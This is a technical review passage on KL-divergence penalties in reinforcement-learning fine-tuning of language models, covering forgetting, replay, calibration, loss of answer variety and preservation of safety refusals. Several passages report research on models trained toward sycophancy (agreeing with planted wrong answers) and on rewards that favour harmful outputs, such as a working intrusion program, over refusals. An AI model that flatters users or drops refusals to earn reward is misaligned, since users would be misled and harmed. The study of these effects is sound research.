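OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, on human demonstrations and then training it using PPO with a penalty in the reward (β = 0.02). According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on four public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage; and a test of translation from French to English.

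Raising β never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it substantially reduced the reward on validation prompts. The choice of prompts probably explains this better than the choice of reference model. The reference was the fine-tuned model, which may already have lost some of GPT-3's abilities, but using GPT-3 itself gave similar results. The penalty compared the two models only on customer requests, such as brainstorming and story writing. In a similar set of requests, just 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text, as SQuAD and DROP do, so matching GPT-3 on customer requests apparently did little to restore its reading comprehension.

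The team had more success with replay, which means continuing to train on old data. To the usual penalised objective they added a term that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text:

γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ, set to 27.8, is the weight of the new term. Training used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement-learning response, or about two million in total. Adding the term reduced the declines on all the benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. When the team varied γ, one value reversed the declines on SQuAD and DROP with little reduction in reward, but the main models still trailed GPT-3 on both benchmarks and on translation. Human labellers liked the models about equally with and without the term.

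Replay is also a kind of divergence penalty. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, the average of log π(z) over D equals −KL(D ‖ π) plus a constant independent of the policy. Unlike the usual penalty, replay measures divergence on old inputs, and from the text instead of a reference model.

In the earlier example, the reference model answers a factual question correctly 90% of the time, but the policy does so only 60% of the time after training on mathematics. If the question never appears among the training prompts, the reference-model penalty does not act on it directly. Suppose the pretraining text gives the right answer 95% of the time. Whenever replay includes such a passage, the expected gradient on the right answer's logit is γ · (0.95 − 0.60), which pushes the answer's probability up towards 95%. Replay can therefore make the policy better than the reference model, which may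 be how the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's.

### Divergence on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that divergence on the training prompts is closely related to forgetting on other tasks, whereas the InstructGPT result suggests only a weak relationship. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

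For each task, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO. They then compared the best scores each method achieved on old benchmarks at a given accuracy on the new task. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them much more for similar accuracy, especially in mathematics, where the model imitated solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The pattern was the same for a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

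None of these reinforcement-learning runs had a reference-model penalty. The models retained their abilities because training on their own samples implicitly limits drift. A further experiment on the chemistry questions supports this explanation. A model trained by reinforcing only its own correct responses forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model that learned from both good and bad responses by other models forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

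To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train thousands of times. They pretrained it on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tested whether it could still classify the clothing. The digit task accepted any label with the right parity, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network could therefore solve the task in many ways, like a language model answering a question that has many valid answers.

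For each measurement, the table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains. The divergences were measured on the digits, not the clothing.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(ρ ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ ρ) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

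For the language models, KL(ρ ‖ π) on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The R² values for weight changes were low, which is a reason to be cautious about judging forgetting by how many weights stayed the same. The best predictor was the forward KL, the direction that k3 in the loss follows at each token. But the reverse KL did almost as well, so this only weakly supports using k3.

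Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence deliberately. Supervised training on labels drawn from ρ₊, here the pretrained network restricted to digits of the right parity, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning produced the same balance of learning and forgetting as that network. In this small setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, regardless of the training algorithm.

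They also prove that, with a binary reward, policy gradient converges to ρ₊, the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. If this held in practice, a penalty would add nothing. But the proof assumes that at each step the policy fits its own correct responses almost completely before sampling again. A policy that can represent any distribution would reach ρ₊ in one such step. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps, which can lead away from ρ₊, as in the earlier example with two right answers. The toy experiment also counts against the strong form of the claim, because training on ρ₊ should not have beaten reinforcement learning if reinforcement learning had already found the closest policy.

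The fact that KL divergence predicts forgetting does not show that a KL penalty reduces forgetting. Runs with higher learning rates or more training steps tend to diverge more, learn more and forget more. A penalty could reduce both divergence and forgetting just by making the policy learn less, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training early. A useful test would compare penalised and unpenalised policies that perform equally well on the new task. The paper lists a toy version of GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but does not report its results separately.

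### Training with and without the penalty

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty's effect more directly in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering datasets in sequence. At the end, its average accuracy across all seven was 60.0% with GRPO and the penalty (β = 0.01), 59.5% with GRPO and no penalty, and 54.0% with supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that the penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning preserves earlier tasks.

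That conclusion fits the averages, but training without the penalty became unstable on the last three datasets, and the researchers restarted it from earlier checkpoints until it converged. The 59.5% is therefore what training without the penalty can reach after several attempts, and the worst forgetting may have occurred in the runs they discarded.

Lai and colleagues' results on tests of general ability are more favourable to the penalty. MMMU contains university-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object appears in a picture. They ran each test twice, once asking the model to reason first and once asking it to answer directly.

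| Benchmark | Prompt | Before training | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Reason first | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Reason first | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE | Reason first | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| MMMU | Answer directly | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer directly | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE | Answer directly | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

When the models reasoned first, the penalised one scored higher on all three tests, by 14 points on POPE. But the unpenalised model did better on POPE when it answered directly, so it could still recognise the objects. Its reasoning about them had deteriorated and now led it to report objects that weren't there. A model can therefore score lower on a benchmark because it has become worse at one way of answering, even though it still has the knowledge.

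Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that tests like these understate forgetting. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, whose pretraining data may have included similar material, making it easy to retain. Luo and colleagues instead used five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, grid navigation, mathematics, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models on these in sequence, using GRPO with β = 0.04 or with no penalty. The last column below, calculated from their stage-by-stage results, shows the average drop in score on the first four tasks between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence.

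| Model and penalty | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy at the end | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, none | 55.9 | 44.3 | 14.5 |
| 2B, β = 0.04 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 8.1 |
| 4B, none | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| 4B, β = 0.04 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |

Luo and colleagues say that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. Their results support the second claim better than the first, because the penalised models lost only about 60% as much as the unpenalised ones. Part of that difference comes from weaker learning, since a model that learns less has less to lose. The penalised 2B model reached only 26% on navigation and ended at 4%, while the unpenalised one reached 55% and ended at 17%. But the penalised 4B model learned navigation better than the unpenalised one, at 54% against 46%, and kept more of it, at 33% against 15%. With one result per setting, it is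 hard to say whether model size or chance explains the difference between the 2B and 4B results.

The same study shows that reinforcement learning without a penalty can damage abilities the model already had. On 11 general benchmarks, the average score after unpenalised GRPO fell from 50.1 to 43.9 for the 2B model, from 59.5 to 53.1 for the 4B model and from 59.7 to 55.0 for an 8B model. The 4B model improved from 56.9 to 65.1 on one test of mathematics with pictures, but dropped from 68.2 to 47.6 on questions about everyday photographs. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score more at all three sizes. Luo and colleagues do not report these benchmarks for the penalised models, so the results do not show whether the penalty prevents these losses.

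It is also unclear why their models forgot more than those of Lai and colleagues. The newer tasks may explain the difference, but so may the learning rate, which was five times as high. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), a third study of forgetting, attributes retention to training on the model's own samples and gives the penalty a limited role.

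These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning gets most of its advantage over supervised fine-tuning without the penalty. The penalty sometimes adds stability and some retention, but it also reduces learning, and that loss can outweigh the benefit.

### Divergence on the old prompts

Luo and colleagues trace the penalty's weakness to where it is computed. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old prompts, while the penalty limits change on new ones. Write π₀ for the policy before it learns a new task, and K for the average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) per token on an old task's prompts, with prefixes from π₀. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and responses have at most H tokens, they prove that

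|old-task reward of π₀ − old-task reward of π| ≤ √(H · K / 2)

By the chain rule, H · K is the divergence of the whole response, so this bound is Pinsker's inequality applied to the old task, and it is just as loose for long responses. At the 2,048-token limit used in the experiments, the bound allows any fall in accuracy once the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token.

The usual penalty can stand in for K only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. If no prompt is more than M times as common in the old task as in the new one, the average whole-response KL on the old prompts is at most M times the average on the new prompts. For example, if M = 10 and the average in training is 0.01 nats, the average on the old prompts is at most 0.1 nats, so accuracy on them can fall by at most 22 points. If some old prompts never occur in the new training, as when a model trains on mathematics but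 should remember history, M is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found is consistent with the lack of a guarantee. The same weights produce the answers to old and new prompts, so more drift on the new prompts will often mean more drift on the old ones. But the amount of forgetting per nat of drift can differ between tasks, and a developer cannot determine it from the training prompts alone.

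Old prompts are not always available, so Luo and colleagues designed a method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), that limits changes to the weights instead. When the policy equals π₀, both K and its gradient are zero. Close to that point, K is therefore roughly quadratic in the weight changes. If interactions between weights are ignored,

K ≈ ½ Σₖ Fₖ · (θₖ − θ′ₖ)²

where θₖ is the current value of weight k and θ′ₖ its value before the new task. Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly that weight affects the old policy's token probabilities. Calculating it would require old prompts and extra gradients, so CPO uses a shortcut. It assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones that matter most to it. After each task, it adds the 2.5% of weights in each matrix that moved furthest to a protected set (10% for the smallest model), and during later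 tasks it penalises the absolute size of any change to them.

Luo and colleagues added CPO to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio per response. The table gives average accuracy across the five tasks at the end of training.

| Model | GSPO | GSPO with CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| 4B | 55.9 | 67.3 |
| 8B | 55.6 | 67.5 |

The 4B model learned the tasks almost as well with CPO as without it, with average accuracy just after each task of 69.7% and 70.1% respectively. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. Penalising squared changes gave 57.4%, which fits the theory poorly, because the approximation above leads to a squared penalty. The researchers suggest that a squared penalty allows many small changes, which add up.

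CPO is better suited to preserving earlier reinforcement-learning tasks than to preserving pretraining knowledge. It protects no weights during the first task. In later tasks, it protects the weights that changed during reinforcement learning, which may not be the ones that store what the model learned in pretraining. The 4B model's score on everyday photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4, although its average on the general benchmarks rose to 64.3, above its average before training.

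### Replaying old data

Replay measures behaviour on old inputs directly, so it does not depend on new prompts resembling old ones or on guesses about which weights matter. But little evidence compares it with the penalty. The clearest comparison is in InstructGPT, where replay restored more of the lost ability and reduced reward less.

Lai and colleagues tested replay with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model and three tasks. Without replay, final accuracy averaged 4.4 points below the best level reached on each task. Using 25% replay reduced the gap to 2.8 points, while switching to reinforcement learning with GRPO reduced it to 0.4. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning with replay, so it doesn't show whether replay would work better than a penalty in reinforcement learning.

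A developer can also combine the two ideas by computing the reference-model penalty on old prompts. The reference model answers prompts that cover the abilities worth keeping, and the developer penalises KL(ρ ‖ π) on those responses. The prompts don't need known correct answers, and if the reference is the model as it was before training on the new task, the penalty limits the same divergence as the bound from Luo and colleagues. They consider such a penalty impractical for large models because of the computation it requires and because old data may be private or unavailable. These objections are weaker for a developer who still has suitable prompts, since a frozen reference model has to generate its responses only once.

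Both forms of replay protect mainly what the sample covers. A fact that appears in one pretraining document in a million would have come up about twice in InstructGPT's two million replayed examples. Broad skills such as reading comprehension come up often in any large sample of text, so replay is likely to preserve them much better than rare facts.

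## Whether the penalty protects calibration and variety of answers

Training can leave a model's knowledge intact but make its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in half its answers but right on 70% of them, and 60% confident in the other half and right on 60%, its ECE is 0.10.

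Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to its own output, such as the letter it picks in a multiple-choice test, while stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a reasoning model usually commits to an answer before writing it down, so the tokens of the final answer have a high probability whether or not the answer is right. The reference-model penalty acts directly on token probabilities, but it acts on stated confidence only if the training responses include such statements.

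### How the reward sharpens the reference model

The penalty does not hold confidence fixed, even in theory. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so a small β turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the effect for rewards learned from human comparisons. If a share p of raters prefers one of two responses, the ideal policy gives that response a probability proportional to ρ · p^(1/β), where ρ is its probability under the reference model. If 80% of raters prefer it and the reference model produces both responses equally often, then at β = 0.1 the raters' four-to-one preference becomes odds of 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one.

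In one case this sharpening is the same as a change of temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. If the reward is a constant a times the log of the reference probability, plus any other constant, the ideal policy is

q(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + a/β)

This is the reference model at temperature β/(β + a). The case a = 1 would arise if raters' preferences matched the reference model's own probabilities.

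Suppose a calibrated reference model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the four options of a question. With a = 1 and β = 0.5, the ideal policy cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Over many such questions, its top choice is still right only 40% of the time, so it is overconfident by 24 percentage points. Sampling from it at temperature 3 restores the original probabilities exactly.

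Adjusting the temperature cannot undo a change in the order of the options. If an answer check rewards the 30% option at β = 0.5, that option rises to 76% and becomes the most likely, and no positive temperature will reverse the new order. The higher confidence is justified on this question because the option is right, but the policy may become equally confident on new questions without becoming equally accurate. A single temperature also cannot correct the policy if training has sharpened its answer distributions more on some questions than on others.

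Longer responses add another difficulty, because software applies temperature to each token, while the reward sharpens the distribution over whole responses. Suppose the reference model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A is followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and B always has the same ending. A reward that squares the probability of each whole response cuts A to 18% after renormalization, because A's probability is split ten ways. Applying temperature 2 to each token raises A only to 32%, and restoring 60% would require applying the temperature to whole responses.

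Slocum and colleagues build a whole-response temperature into training by splitting the KL penalty into its two parts, cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy. Penalising cross-entropy favours responses that are likely under the reference model. They weight the cross-entropy by β and the entropy by α, which makes the ideal policy the usual one at a whole-response temperature of α/β. At a whole-response temperature of 2, short stories became more varied and stayed mostly fluent, whereas an ordinary DPO model sampled at a token temperature of 1.4 drifted into strings of non-words. The method also improved calibration on multiple-choice tests, although quality fell when α was too high.

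The KL penalty is only partly to blame for the loss of variety. The penalty includes an entropy term, which is the only part of the standard objective that directly rewards variety, but at the usual values of β this term is too weak to prevent the loss. Raising β would strengthen it but would also tie the policy more closely to the reference model.

### Calibration before and after training

The first evidence came from models trained on human feedback. According to *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that this training worsened the model's calibration. Slocum and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) for similar overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, and say that changing the temperature corrects this well. That fits the theory, since the answer to such a question is a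 single token.

Results for reasoning models are more mixed. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with β = 0. They report ECE and a positive calibration error (PCE), which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Type of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
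|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Stated | Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes overconfidence worse, but only one of the four error measures, PCE, rose, and its values are hard to interpret. The paper's formula for PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can never be larger than ECE, yet the trained model has a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. The reported values must come from a different calculation, perhaps an average over only the overconfident bins.

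The token-probability measure of confidence is the probability of the entire response, so it also rises when a policy only loses variety. A policy that repeats one solution word for word has a confidence near 1, whether the solution is right or wrong, while a policy that reaches the same answer in a thousand different wordings gives each wording a low probability.

Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. Correct responses tend to be more confident, so reinforcing them raises average confidence. But in their proof, they hold accuracy fixed when computing the effect on calibration. Suppose correct responses to a question have an average confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises accuracy by 10 points and average confidence by 1 point, so overconfidence shrinks.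 Overconfidence grows when training makes individual responses more confident, or when the model is asked questions on which its accuracy has not improved.

Damani and colleagues found this difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, again without a penalty, on either mathematics or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured the ECE of the trained model's stated confidence on the same kind of task and on unrelated ones.

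| Training task | Test | Before training | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Same task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Same task | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other tasks | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and calibration improved. On the unrelated tasks, accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 53.9% and calibration got worse.

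A third study, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), did use a penalty. It trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO at β = 0.1, rewarding the model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt and for sounding certain. ECE on 1,000 general-knowledge questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). The penalty may have limited the damage, or the training may have been too short to cause much.

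None of these three studies varied β, so the penalty's own effect on calibration in reinforcement learning is unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from DPO. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence between two models limits how much their ECE can differ, and in their experiments a larger β limited the rise in ECE. But staying close to the reference model also preserves its errors. Qwen3-8B was already poorly calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE above 0.3, before Ma and colleagues trained it.

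### Rewarding calibration directly

The calibration reward in Damani and colleagues' experiments asks the model to state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts a squared error, known as the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately and choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some penalties for miscalibration don't encourage both. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is 30% likely to be right, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0.

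Training with the calibration reward gave accuracy close to that of ordinary training, at 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did.

Other researchers had less success with the same reward. In Ma and colleagues' runs, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy peaked around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. On one dataset, a model used only three confidence values: 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

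Ma and colleagues avoid most of the loss by separating the two goals. The reasoning tokens get an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get an advantage based on how close that number is to the midpoint between the response's own correctness and its group's success rate. This gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Neither approach used a reference-model penalty.

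### Why rare correct answers stay rare

The ideal policy also determines how much variety survives training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two responses under it:

log[q(y₁)/q(y₂)] = log[ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, which is why B stayed twice as probable as C in the earlier example. A correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another correct answer stays 15 times rarer at every β. Lowering β to encourage exploration makes both more common relative to wrong answers, but doesn't change the ratio between them.

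If two responses' rewards differ even slightly, a small β makes the ideal policy almost certain to choose the one with the higher reward. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of choosing that response over the other by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. This matters most with learned reward models, which rarely give two equally good responses the same score.

When a rare response has a higher reward than a common one, the penalty coefficient β determines which of them the ideal policy is more likely to give. In one simulation, a common response had a reward of 0.75, and a response about 6.7 times rarer under the reference model had a reward of 1. According to the formula, the rarer response should become the more likely one when β falls below 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

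GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the stated objective, not a failure of optimisation. Their argument is convincing for unequal rewards, but with equal rewards it explains only why rare answers stay rare, not why they disappear. In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a reward of 1. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The ideal policy would have kept producing both in the original proportions, so the complete collapse must have come largely from the path training took.

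### Making good answers equally common

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the ideal policy gives all good responses the same probability. In each batch, it picks as an anchor z the response that the reference model finds most likely among those above a quality threshold. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · [log ρ(z) − log ρ(y)]

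The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives the two right answers, B and C, probabilities of 20% and 10%, C's reward rises from 1 to 1.35 at β = 0.5, and the ideal policy produces each answer 40% of the time. MARA also changes how training proceeds. After the usual penalty is subtracted, a good response's total reward depends on its probability under the policy and no longer on its own reference probability, so the reward falls as the response becomes more common.

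In the random-number task, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often in many MARA runs. A harder test used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests, and a different reward model to score its responses to new prompts.

| Training | Reward on new prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct ideas in 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
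| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased the variety of wording but not the variety of meaning, which stayed below that of the untrained model. The gain in distinct ideas is clear only for the forward-KL version, because the standard errors are about 0.25. A likely reason is that MARA treats every wording as a separate response, so an unusual phrasing of a common idea gets the same kind of bonus as a new idea. In drug design, an unusual molecule is a different result. MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules there than a standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they were no more diverse in structure.

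### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training itself. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ its reward minus the policy's average reward. If each outcome has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, then

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

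The more common of two equally good outcomes therefore gains probability faster, as B did compared with C in the earlier example of unpenalised training. But the equation describes expected reward alone, and a KL penalty adds a term that pushes the odds of equally rewarded outcomes back towards the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that this effect makes collapse inevitable whatever the exploration or regularisation.

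Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in its group corrects the feedback that favors common outcomes. In a group of 16, the rewards for an outcome that appears eight times are doubled, while the reward for one that appears once is multiplied by 16. If the original rewards are equal, both outcomes then have the same total weight. The ideal policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This suits problems with several good solutions, but a hundred outcomes with a reward of 0.01 each would together be as common as one with a reward of 1.

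They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known set of valid solutions. Both versions of GRPO included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
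| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but the gain on causal graphs varies with the settings. The method found between 17.6% and 43.9% of the valid graphs, depending on the group size and the cap on the scaling factor. It also needs a way to tell when two responses contain the same solution. In a grid-navigation test, the policy kept reaching both destinations but settled on a few routes to each, so the method can keep final answers varied without keeping the reasoning varied.

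A penalty can slow the loss of variety without preventing it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to turn questions into database queries. One run had no penalty, and the other started with β = 0.005, lowered it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removed the penalty after 80. The policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty and to 0.20 with it, and the penalised run finished about 2% more accurate. This fits Dymetman's suggestion of lowering β during training, but Yue and colleagues found lower pass@128 with a small constant penalty than with none. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety, since a policy can vary its wording while always using the same method.

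### Forward KL as a way to keep variety

Penalising forward KL instead seems likely to preserve variety, because forward KL rises sharply when the trained model stops giving answers that the reference model gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that penalties using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average, improved both pass@1 and pass@k compared with reverse KL. Models trained with forward KL used several styles of solution, while those trained with reverse KL settled on one. For DPO, Wang and colleagues find that these divergences offer a better balance between reward and variety.

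GX-Chen and colleagues are more sceptical of forward KL. Its ideal policy also keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so rare ones stay rare. When rewards differ, forward KL concentrates probability less than reverse KL does, but can still concentrate it heavily. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, then at β = 0.001 forward KL makes the better one 200 times as common as the other, compared with 10⁴³ times under reverse KL. In the random-number task, ordinary training with forward KL also failed to keep both answers.

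The two sets of findings are compatible if forward KL helps mainly during training. *The Choice of Divergence* describes its penalty as an anchor dataset that makes the model keep rehearsing what it originally knew. When the responses come from the reference model, training still includes solutions that the policy has stopped producing, and raises their probability. GRPO's k3 penalty cannot do this because it uses only the policy's samples. A developer who wants forward KL to preserve variety should therefore sample from the reference model. Some of those samples will be wrong, but the developer can remove them before training if the answers can be checked automatically.

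## Whether the penalty protects safety tuning

After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, using example responses, human preferences or both. A penalty in a later training stage can preserve those refusals only if the reference model already refuses such requests.

Reference models differ greatly in how often they respond harmfully to harmful prompts. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave 1,000 such prompts to several Qwen2.5 models and used a classifier to count harmful responses. The harmful response rate was 62.6% for a 7-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics, 26.1% for the general base model of the same size and 14.3% for its instruction-tuned version. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used a different set of 330 harmful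 instructions. The base model Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6% of them, while its safety-tuned chat version complied with none.

Suppose the reference is a base model that complies with a harmful request 60% of the time. A policy that complies only 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.86 nats on that request, so the penalty works against safety training. If the reference is instead a safety-tuned model that complies 1% of the time, a policy that returns to 60% has a divergence of 2.1 nats, and the penalty discourages that return. An instruction-tuned reference falls between these two cases, and a penalty towards it also preserves its failures to refuse harmful requests.

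### A theorem about reward and safety

Cho and colleagues analyse what penalised training with a verifiable reward does to safety. They assume that each response follows one of a finite number of paths, such as refusing or working through the request. For path r, let g(r) be its chance of earning the reward and s(r) its chance of being safe. The ideal policy q reweights the reference model's paths by the usual factor, w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), so on any one prompt safety changes by

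Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the reference model's paths. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Without independence, the change is at most √χ²(q ‖ ρ).

The result depends on three assumptions. First, training changes only how often the model takes each path, not how safe or successful the path is. This fails if the model complies as often as before but learns to give more dangerous detail. Second, training reaches the ideal policy, which real runs often fail to do. Third, safety is independent of reward. This fails whenever a harmful response earns the reward and a refusal does not.

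For example, a prompt might ask for a program that breaks into a computer, while the test checks only whether the program works. If the reference model refuses 99% of the time and writes a working program 1% of the time, the ideal policy writes one 6.9% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a probability to change by 9.9, which guarantees nothing because a probability can change by at most 1.

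Cho and colleagues suggest giving no reward outside the target task. Then w would be constant on harmful requests, and the ideal policy would match the reference model there. This holds only if the penalty applies to those requests, but a training run on mathematics problems never samples them.

### Safety before and after reasoning training

The same study tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after reasoning training. Four sets cover hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and harmful questions, and the fifth, I-BeaverTails, is a broad mixture. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on I-BeaverTails, by far the largest set.

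| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6 | 38.0 |
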